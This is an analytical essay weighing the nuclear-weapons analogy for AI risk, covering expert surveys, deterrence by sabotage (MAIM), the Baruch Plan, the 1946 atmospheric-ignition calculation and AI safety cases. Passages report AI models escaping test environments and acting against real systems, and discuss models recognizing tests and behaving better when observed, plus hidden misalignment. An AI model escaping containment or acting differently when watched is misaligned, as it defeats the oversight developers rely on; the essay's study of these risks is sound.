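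In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% of respondents gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). According to the institute's full report, 26% gave it at least a 10% chance, while most put the risk between 1% and just under 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

To compare the two 5% figures, each has to become a yearly rate. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year and adds up to 5% over n years, the yearly chance r satisfies

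(1 − r)^n = 0.95, so r = 1 − 0.95^(1/n)

The annual rate r is about 0.24% for the nuclear forecast, which covers about 21 years (2024 to 2045), and about 0.21% for the AI forecast, which covers about 24 years (2026 to 2050). These rates are close enough that a journalist could write a headline saying security experts think AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

But the closeness of the two figures proves very little, because the nuclear 5% is a median, while the AI 5% is the edge of an answer range. 40% of respondents chose that range or a higher one, so the median for AI was below 5% if everyone gave a number. Some respondents were probably too unsure to answer, though, and the median among those who did answer could have been higher. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers both to this question and to one about how much risk would be acceptable.

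The choice of respondents matters much more than the gap between the two rates. If the superforecasters' 1% replaces the specialists' 5%, the yearly rate for nuclear weapons drops from 0.24% to about 0.05%, and AI appears more than four times as dangerous as nuclear weapons. IST found its respondents, all in the United States, through professional contacts and their recommendations, and says they may be unusually interested in AI risk. It had no superforecasters to compare with those in the nuclear study.

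A constant yearly rate also suits nuclear weapons better than AI. Thousands of warheads are ready for use this year, as they were last year, but AI able to kill 10 million people may not exist yet. If the risk began only after 2032, IST's median date for AGI, the same 5% would be spread over 17 years, at about 0.30% a year.

People also seem to choose 5% for events they consider unlikely but worth worrying about. Williams and colleagues note that in 2015 security experts gave a median estimate of 5% for a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years. That war killed about 80 million people, so the threshold was about eight times the 10 million deaths Williams and colleagues used, but the median was the same. Since people give 5% for 10 million deaths, for 80 million, and for the extinction or disempowerment of humanity, finding the same figure in two surveys is weak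 evidence that the two dangers are equally likely.

Finally, some of IST's respondents may have been thinking of a nuclear war that AI helped start, which could count in both surveys. Of the respondents with relevant expertise who answered separate nuclear questions, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings of an attack among their three greatest concerns.

IST also reports a figure of 33% for AI operating beyond human control within ten years, which is easy to mistake for a result about catastrophe. The press release describes it as the share of respondents who expected this to happen, but the full report gives it as the median probability that respondents assigned. That probability is far higher than the chance that most of them gave to 10 million deaths, so they must have thought that people could lose control of AI without a disaster on that scale.

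### The evidence behind the estimates

Even if two surveys produced the same probability in the same way, the nuclear estimate would be better supported than the AI one. The effects of nuclear weapons are known from two uses in war and more than 2,000 tests. Forecasters already know that a warhead can destroy a city, so they have to judge how likely leaders are to use one and how far a war would then spread.

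Forecasters estimating the probability of nuclear war can draw on a record of near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In 1979, a training program made American warning computers falsely show a large Soviet attack. These incidents show how a war could start by mistake, though historians disagree about how close some of them came to causing one. People also disagree about whether safeguards prevented war, as optimists believe, or whether it was luck.

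Nuclear specialists can also break their estimates into parts, some of which can be checked within a few years. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median specialist gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and thought it would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe from about 5% to 10%. Scenarios with an invasion therefore account for 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5 percentage points, half of the overall 5%. If 2030 passes without an invasion, the specialist should lower the estimate to about 3.3%.

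The absence of a nuclear catastrophe since 1945 is weak evidence for choosing between the specialists' estimate and the superforecasters'. At the specialists' rate of 0.24% a year, the chance of going 81 years without a catastrophe is 0.9976^81, or about 82%. At the superforecasters' rate of 0.05% a year, it is about 96%. The record does count against much higher rates. In 2005, security experts gave a median chance of 20% to a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one would be only about 16%.

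AI has no record of this kind, because no AI system has caused deaths on anything near the scale in question. The evidence consists of incidents, laboratory tests and arguments about what more capable systems would do. In July and August 2026, companies and a British government institute disclosed several cases in which AI models had escaped the limits of their tests and acted against real computer systems. These cases are evidence that developers can't always contain their models. But getting from a hacked company to 10 million deaths would take several more steps, such as obtaining a weapon or disabling essential services for months, and no incident has shown whether an AI could complete such a sequence.

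Without a record of AI catastrophes, estimates of their probability depend more on which arguments a person finds convincing. The tournament's results fit this. The specialists' median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was twice the superforecasters', while for an AI catastrophe it was almost six times as high. The lack of a record doesn't make the probability low, however. There was no record of nuclear weapons in 1940 either, and a forecaster who relied on past wars would have missed them.

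Estimates for AI could change a lot with new evidence. IST stopped collecting survey answers on July 15, before the public learned of the summer's incidents. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the survey, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

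## The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, premise by premise

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so people who want to know how governments should handle advanced AI often reason from nuclear weapons, which have existed for more than eighty years. They argue by analogy that because AI resembles nuclear weapons in some known ways, what helped with nuclear weapons should also help with AI. The strength of this argument depends more on which similarities the two share than on how many.

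### How to judge an argument by analogy

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out a widely used method for assessing analogies. The first step is to list the features the two things share, the features in which they differ, and the features nobody has established yet. Hesse called these the positive, negative and neutral analogies. The conclusion always concerns something in the neutral group, because the features in the other two groups are already known. The next step is to check whether the shared features are the ones that produce the result in the familiar case.

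Sound and light show why the last step matters. Both bounce off surfaces, bend around obstacles and behave as waves, but these similarities don't settle whether light needs a medium. Sound needs air or some other material to travel through because it consists of moving matter. Light doesn't consist of moving matter and needs no medium, though many nineteenth-century physicists thought it travelled through one, which they called the ether.

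*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* notes that sharing many properties is often no reason to expect two things to share another, unless a further premise connects them. In a 2010 book on analogy, Paul Bartha asks for two such premises. One is an explicit account of how certain features lead to the result in the familiar case. The other is a reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it. A single difference can therefore ruin an analogy if it affects a feature the account relies on. Many other differences may be harmless, such as the fact that AI produces no radiation, which doesn't affect whether it could give one country power over the rest.

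Analogies can also be useful without proving anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes their heuristic role, suggesting ideas, from their role in justifying conclusions. Writers on AI don't always keep the two apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model partly because nuclear deterrence offers "shared intuitions within the AI community". Shared intuitions are a good reason to explain a problem in nuclear terms, but they aren't evidence that nuclear solutions would work for AI.

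### The full argument

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. AI could kill people on the scale of a nuclear war.
2. It could give one state a decisive advantage over all the others.
3. Rivalry pushes states to build it despite the danger.
4. Governments can monitor its key inputs.
5. Deterrence and arms control, which have helped to prevent nuclear war, therefore suit AI too.

Deterrence and arms control rest on different premises. States could want to deter each other from building AI that gives a decisive advantage, even if that AI never killed anyone. Arms control requires a danger that both rivals want to avoid and a way to check that they keep their promises. Disproving one premise may therefore undermine the case for only one of the two policies.

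| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments fear that a rival will get ahead | Yes | Yes | Shared |
| Production needs scarce equipment or material | Yes | Yes, for now | Shared |
| Main developers | States | Private companies | Different |
| Copying | Each warhead needs new material | Anyone who has the file can copy a trained model | Different |
| Can act without orders | No | To some extent | Different |
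| Can kill hundreds of millions of people | Yes | Not established | Unknown |
| Gives its first owner lasting dominance | It did not | Not established | Unknown |

### AI could kill on a nuclear scale

Explosives aren't the only way to kill millions of people. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed about 50 million by common estimates, and a sufficiently capable AI might help someone design a deadlier pathogen. Someone might also use it to disable power and water across whole countries, or it might escape human control and do either of these things itself. Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary enormously, but most are too high for a government to ignore.

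The best objection is that a detonated warhead destroys a city by itself, whereas AI has to act through something else, such as a pathogen, a power grid or an army. Each of these gives people a chance to intervene. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a suspicious request, and an engineer can disconnect a compromised plant. The danger from AI therefore depends on how well society defends itself, which is hardly true of a nuclear explosion.

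In February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks discussed the comparison at a workshop in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they considered the catastrophic effects of using nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, but those of AI uncertain, changing and spread across military and civilian life. That leaves the premise in Hesse's neutral group. But the premise is only that AI *could* kill on this scale, and a plausible way for that to happen is enough to support it. That possibility is a reason to investigate and take precautions, but a much weaker reason to threaten war.

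### AI could give one state a decisive advantage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if only one country had AI scientists and engineers better than any human, it could quickly develop weapons its rivals could not match, and perhaps a defense against their nuclear missiles. They are less concerned with any particular weapon than with the speed of invention, because a rival might learn to counter one new device but would always be facing the next.

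The nuclear record gives this premise little support. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. In 1948 the American stockpile was only about 50 bombs, and American leaders had strong reasons not to use them. Superintelligence would have to differ from the atomic bomb to bring dominance.

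In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any lead would be large enough. China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and it could steal a finished model. Nuclear powers could also protect their missiles well enough to keep the ability to strike back. A commenter on the proposal's side replies that a short lead in time can become a long lead in ability if progress accelerates. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the earlier pace.

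In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Michael Mazarr expects a slower transition, with superintelligence arriving through many small steps and in some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would still have to build weapons. This objection is strong for physical weapons but weaker for cyberattacks, which need no factory. The premise therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly a country can use the results, and nuclear history provides almost no evidence about either.

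### Rivalry pushes states to build it despite the danger

The pressure to race is the easiest resemblance to defend. A government that fears its rival will get a powerful technology first has a reason to hurry, even if it would prefer that nobody had it. RAND has published a mathematical model in which states decide whether to speed up AGI development by weighing the benefits of being first against the risks they perceive. Employees of the leading AI companies described the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier*.

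AI differs from the bomb, however, in that it may endanger whoever builds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 10 to a state, coming second costs it 10, and an AI catastrophe costs it 100. If both states hold back, each gets 0. If either races, or both do, the catastrophe has probability r. When the rival holds back, racing is worth

10(1 − r) − 100r = 10 − 110r

This is positive only while r is below 1/11, or about 9%. Above that, a state that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. But if the rival is racing anyway, the danger exists whatever the state does, so the state does better to race and perhaps come first. Two sensible governments could then both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

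A reliable way to check on the rival would be very valuable in that situation. It would have helped less in the nuclear case, because a state could build a bomb with little risk of being harmed by it, and so had a reason to build one even if its rival didn't.

Mazarr objects that governments don't yet see the race this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, he writes, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Those views could change quickly. Rivalry can drive a program even when the rival is far behind, and the program can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, and it went on after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

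### Chips and fissile material as points of control

Governments control nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the material inside them. The design has been hard to keep secret since the 1940s, but a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats advanced AI chips similarly, as the scarce input whose movements governments should track.

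| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed number |
| Change over time | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls as software improves |
| Civilian use | Power reactors mostly use low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb | The same chips serve both purposes |
| Production | Several states can enrich uranium | A few companies make the best chips |
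| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | Several years |

The amounts for fissile material are the International Atomic Energy Agency's "significant quantities", roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists workshop, argues that a similar figure for AI would be much harder to find. Data, training methods and system design all affect what a given number of chips can do.

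Any limit would also go out of date. If better software each year halved the number of chips a project needs, one that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered thousands of ordinary businesses.

AI chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a hidden stock remains dangerous more or less forever. AI chips wear out or become outdated within years, so a country that loses its supply gradually becomes unable to compete. Large data centers are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. Chip controls therefore look like a good way to limit the largest training projects over the next several years, but a poor way to keep everyone from acquiring a known ability indefinitely.

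A trained AI model is also easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium and test a copy. A spy who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than it took to train it. Inspectors who monitor only training would miss the theft.

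### Private companies and systems that act on their own

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept nearly complete control of them, but private companies build the most advanced AI, mostly for commercial reasons. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and current investment in AI data centers at more than $400 billion. Several people at its workshop thought Washington's repeated calls for a "Manhattan Project" for AI obscured the fact that the government doesn't run AI development and can't manage it through secrecy.

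An arms control treaty between governments therefore works only if each government can control its own companies, which depends on domestic law and politics. Deterrence also becomes harder. A government may mistake a foreign company's product launch for a state program, and an attack on the company's data center would also cut off the hospitals and banks that use it.

Unlike warheads, AI systems can also take actions nobody ordered, as the escapes from test environments in summer 2026 showed. Deterrence works on leaders who fear losing something, so a threat against Beijing or Washington could not restrain a system that neither government controlled. But this difference also makes arms control more attractive, because even rivals have a common interest in not losing control of their systems.

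### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The most developed attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI is the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). It works as follows:

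1. A government sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone may be in danger. Either way the government feels threatened.
2. The government can damage the project. Data centers are large and hard to bury, many laboratories have poor security, and the supply of chips depends on a few companies.
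3. It threatens to do so, starting with covert sabotage such as spoiling a training run. If that fails it moves on to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities.
4. The rival expects this and holds back, or agrees to inspections that show its project is harmless.

The clearest red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement. To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain their red lines in advance, build data centers far from cities and develop ways to verify what happens inside them. The TIME op-ed *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* likens the result to the stability that eventually followed the American nuclear monopoly.

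#### Whether it resembles nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly fails four of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these conditions matter only for retaliation. Under MAD a state strikes back after an attack, while under MAIM it strikes before a rival finishes building its AI. The last column applies their reply to all seven conditions.

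| Condition | Does AI meet it, according to Wildeford and Delaney? | Does sabotage need it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line | No | Yes, at least roughly |
| A visible threat | No | Yes |
| Certainty about who attacked | No | No |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear | No |
| A response that almost certainly succeeds | Unclear | Yes |
| Little chance of losing control of the weapon | Unclear | No |
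| Both sides understand all this | No | Yes |

The reply succeeds on three rows but does not answer the four that sabotage most depends on. It also weakens the analogy. Mazarr points out that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a willingness to strike first.

A closer nuclear parallel is the use of force to stop a country from getting the bomb, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention American action against Iran. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges. But the targets were much weaker states with no nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's program before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, and the United States never attacked the Soviet program. These cases suggest that great powers sabotage the programs of weak countries but usually tolerate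 those of strong ones, which weakens the case for a plan aimed at the United States and China.

#### Detecting progress

Jason Ross Arnold sets out the monitoring problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can see chips and data centers but not a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to build than its American equivalents. Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow or take place at many sites at once. The spying itself can look like an attempt to steal the technology.

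Mistakes are likely even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence services notice 90% of the time when it is, and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. After an alarm, the probability that the danger is real is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 32%

About two in three alarms would be false, but a frightened government might attack anyway. If it thinks domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict an attack would cause, and that the attack would certainly work, it should strike whenever the chance of domination is above 10%.

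Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these risks come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They expect inspections to give states a clearer view of rival projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly notes that states can improve both their view of rival projects and their ability to sabotage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but without inspections a state doesn't know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the race is fair, but it doesn't show that an announced policy of attacking would make false alarms less dangerous.

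#### Unclear red lines

A missile launch is a single event, while companies hand over AI research to machines gradually. Critics call this salami slicing, because no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

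That example is weak because a national blackout would be obvious when it happened, whatever the exact threshold. Still, events since then support the critics. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and no government has publicly treated this as a step toward a red line. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Inspectors could check that far more easily, but governments would have to give up many of AI's benefits to avoid the danger.

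#### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and Stuxnet probably reached only 11% of the centrifuges it could have damaged. In war games that MIRI's author attended, the two sides kept sabotaging each other but continued to build AI, though more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stops voluntarily loses its program, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well try to build AI anyway.

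The argument is easy to put in figures. Let G be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, c the cost of the project and q the chance that sabotage stops it. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − q)G > c

If the gain is 50 times the cost, sabotage must succeed more than 98% of the time to deter the attempt. Adding a punishment as large as the gain would lower that threshold to about 49%, but then the threat is no longer limited to the AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM would still help against a determined rival, which would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. The rival might also choose a less risky way to develop AI.

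#### Escalation

An attack on a data center could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist hacking and covert sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a series of small, well-understood steps would give both sides time to back down.

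Critics who call sabotage too weak and critics who call it too dangerous are partly describing different cases. In the false-alarm example, a government that expects its attack to succeed should strike once the danger reaches 10%. If it expects only a one-in-four chance of success, the threshold rises to 40%, so an alarm indicating a 32% danger doesn't justify an attack. Governments are tempted to use sabotage too early when it works, and threatening it has little effect if it often fails. No one has tried it against a major power's AI program, so leaders could err in either direction.

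MAIM responds to a real problem, since a government may take action if a rival approaches superintelligence. But it is an unconvincing remedy unless monitoring improves a great deal, and if monitoring were that good, governments could probably agree on limits and verify them without threatening to attack each other.

### What critics would use instead

Several critics keep the nuclear comparison but take a different lesson from it. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI and that each make its own systems hard to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War to argue for resilience. Submarines made nuclear war less likely because an enemy couldn't destroy them all at once, and spreading AI across many protected sites might similarly remove the temptation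 to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja would see such protection as a reason for rivals to panic. Who is right depends on whether a rival fears losing its own AI more than it fears the other country's.

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack prefer to compare AI with nuclear winter, the cold and famine that could follow a nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in early 2024, they object to treating AI as a sudden explosion. They argue that the early Cold War encouraged the same all-or-nothing thinking, which drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. They see AI as a disruption that spreads through connected systems in uncertain ways, and they point to disinformation, polarization and fake media as signs that it has begun.

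Their version fits the way AI could do harm better than a comparison with a bomb does, because it directs attention to the systems AI would act through. But it doesn't indicate how much harm to expect. Nuclear winter would kill people because crops fail without sunlight, and nobody has described an equally definite path from polarization to mass death.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the nuclear model more completely. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI normal because they think useful products take time to follow from new methods, organizations take longer still to change how they work, and people can keep control throughout. A normal technology can still change almost everything, as electricity did. They favor resilience, meaning many overlapping defenses against misuse and accidents.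 They oppose nonproliferation because it would leave powerful AI in a few hands and make any failure there more serious.

Recent evidence for this view is mixed. In 2025, AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, so adoption isn't always slow, but the best models still fall short at ordinary staff work. The view also depends on society having time to adapt. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, past experience with electricity or nuclear bombs will be a poor guide.

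Panda's position falls between the two. He thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" that makes its arrival obvious, and that its effects on war could spread over decades, as those of aviation did. Even the signs of nuclear advances were less clear than people remember. When American aircraft detected traces of the first Soviet test in 1949, analysts disagreed about whether it had been a bomb, and President Truman seems to have remained doubtful for years. The workshop's participants concluded that the analogy was informative but incomplete. The resulting policy options are modest, such as banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, testing each military use separately and setting up ways to report incidents.

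### An atomic agency for AI and the Baruch Plan

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which Sam Altman has suggested as a model for AI, mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. It counts their nuclear material and checks that none has gone missing. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty don't have to put their weapons programs under inspection. An exact copy for AI would inspect countries such as Brazil and Norway for secret superintelligence projects, but not the United States or China. It might help limit the spread of dangerous systems, but it wouldn't stop a race between the leading countries.

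An older plan was closer to what people worried about a race would need. In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government that inspections alone would fail, because peaceful and military work looked alike for too long. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then only have to check whether anyone else was doing such work. Applied to AI, this idea would put the largest training projects under joint control. Telling a harmless data center from a dangerous one is at least as hard as telling a power program from a bomb program, so the committee's reasoning also applies here.

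Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added punishments that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before the controls began. To Soviet leaders, the American plan looked like a way to stop Soviet research while the United States kept its weapons and knowledge. The Soviet Union refused to support the plan in December 1946 and tested its own bomb less than three years later.

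*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of papers that make the comparison, takes this failure as a warning against AI proposals that lock in one side's technological lead. The lesson applies whenever a plan asks the side that is behind to stop first and that side distrusts the leader, even if AI is unlike a bomb in other ways. A freeze on AI at today's level would favor whichever country was ahead, so the country behind would have the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union did. A plan in which both sides give up something at each stage, and can check each other's compliance before going further, would at least avoid that objection.

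The warning has limits, because a fairer offer might also have failed. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan that let foreign inspectors into the country. Still, Baruch's terms gave him an easy reason to refuse.

The Nonproliferation Treaty, a later agreement, succeeded by offering something to everyone. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work toward disarmament. Panda thinks a similar bargain for AI would be hard to find. The obvious thing to offer countries that give up building advanced AI is access to it, but they might turn a powerful model against its supplier, which they couldn't easily do with a reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium. An expert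 quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's arms treaties.

Those treaties also took a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, 11 years after Baruch's speech, and the Nonproliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 13 years later. If the forecasts of superhuman AI within a few years are right, governments that wait for a complete agreement will be too late. Governments could still have smaller measures in place by then that need no new institution, such as incident reports and agreed limits on particular uses.

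## What standard of proof the comparison should meet

Before they had seen an atomic bomb work, physicists on the Manhattan Project had to judge whether the new technology could kill everyone. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to a small group of colleagues in Berkeley, California, that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and some fusion reactions between nitrogen nuclei release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

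Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, thought this was wrong almost at once. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that ignition was "incredibly impossible", as Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

### The ignition calculation

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 14, 1946, more than a year after the first bomb test. Some popular accounts wrongly place the report before the test. It compares how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation.

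The gain depends on how many nitrogen nuclei there are, how often they react and how much energy each reaction releases. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the air nearby. The three physicists called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

S = energy lost / energy gained

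The reaction can sustain itself only if S is below 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that fast nuclei react whenever they touch, and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electron volts, about as much as the most energetic of the likely reactions. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, which is more than a thousand times hotter than the middle of an exploding fission bomb.

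A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air, because fast particles escape a small one before they react. The report considers a sphere about 57 meters in radius. Heating it to the dangerous temperature would require fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium completely, even if all the energy went into the air. About one kilogram fissioned in the first nuclear test.

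Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not exclude a more complicated way for the air to burn. They warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination, and they wanted more work done because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had admitted in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be with later bombs, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no explosion could ignite the air or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

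### Three in a million

According to a well-known story, Arthur Compton, who directed much of the early bomb research, would continue only if the chance of destroying the Earth was below about three in a million. The number comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, 17 years after Teller raised the problem. Compton also said that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind", a line that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* repeats. Bethe wrote in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. The interview is therefore weak evidence that the project ever used a numerical threshold.

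The 1946 calculation could not have produced such a number anyway. A safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies, not a probability. If the argument is right, the chance of ignition is zero, and what remains is the chance that the argument is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2010 paper on very unlikely disasters. If X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

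Suppose that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, that a flawed one leaves a 1% chance of disaster, and that a sound one leaves no risk. These numbers are invented, but they give a total risk of one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. American weapon designers made a serious mistake in 1954. They expected a test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but the test yielded 15. The ignition argument deserved more trust than most because it would have held despite quite large errors in one direction.

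### What an equivalent for AI would need

An equivalent argument about AI would need a measurable quantity that has to pass some limit before a catastrophe can happen, and a reason why it can't pass that limit. Nobody has found such a quantity. An AI catastrophe would depend on what a model can do, what it tends to do, who is using it and how people respond, and no conservation law relates these factors.

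In 2025 Max Tegmark of MIT and several colleagues proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of very advanced AI. Their own attempt used games in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. For the same gap in ability, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game but only 10% in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. These results differ so much that it's hard to know which number, if any, applies to a real system.

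Testing can't easily replace a theory either. If a model does nothing dangerous in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is under three in a million would take a million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6.

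#### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts to argue that existing models are safe. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Here Anthropic relies on a chain of verbal claims, whereas the physicists had energy rates. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that is present across most situations and has gone unnoticed. It supports this with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behavior. It uses "unlikely" in two of these claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

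Whether such claims justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% before any testing, and a model passes three tests that a safe model is three times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. If the tests are independent, the odds of misalignment fall from 1 in 4 to 1 in 108, and the chance drops below 1%. But if a misaligned model that fools one test fools all three, the three tests count as one and the chance is still about 8%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks.

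In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

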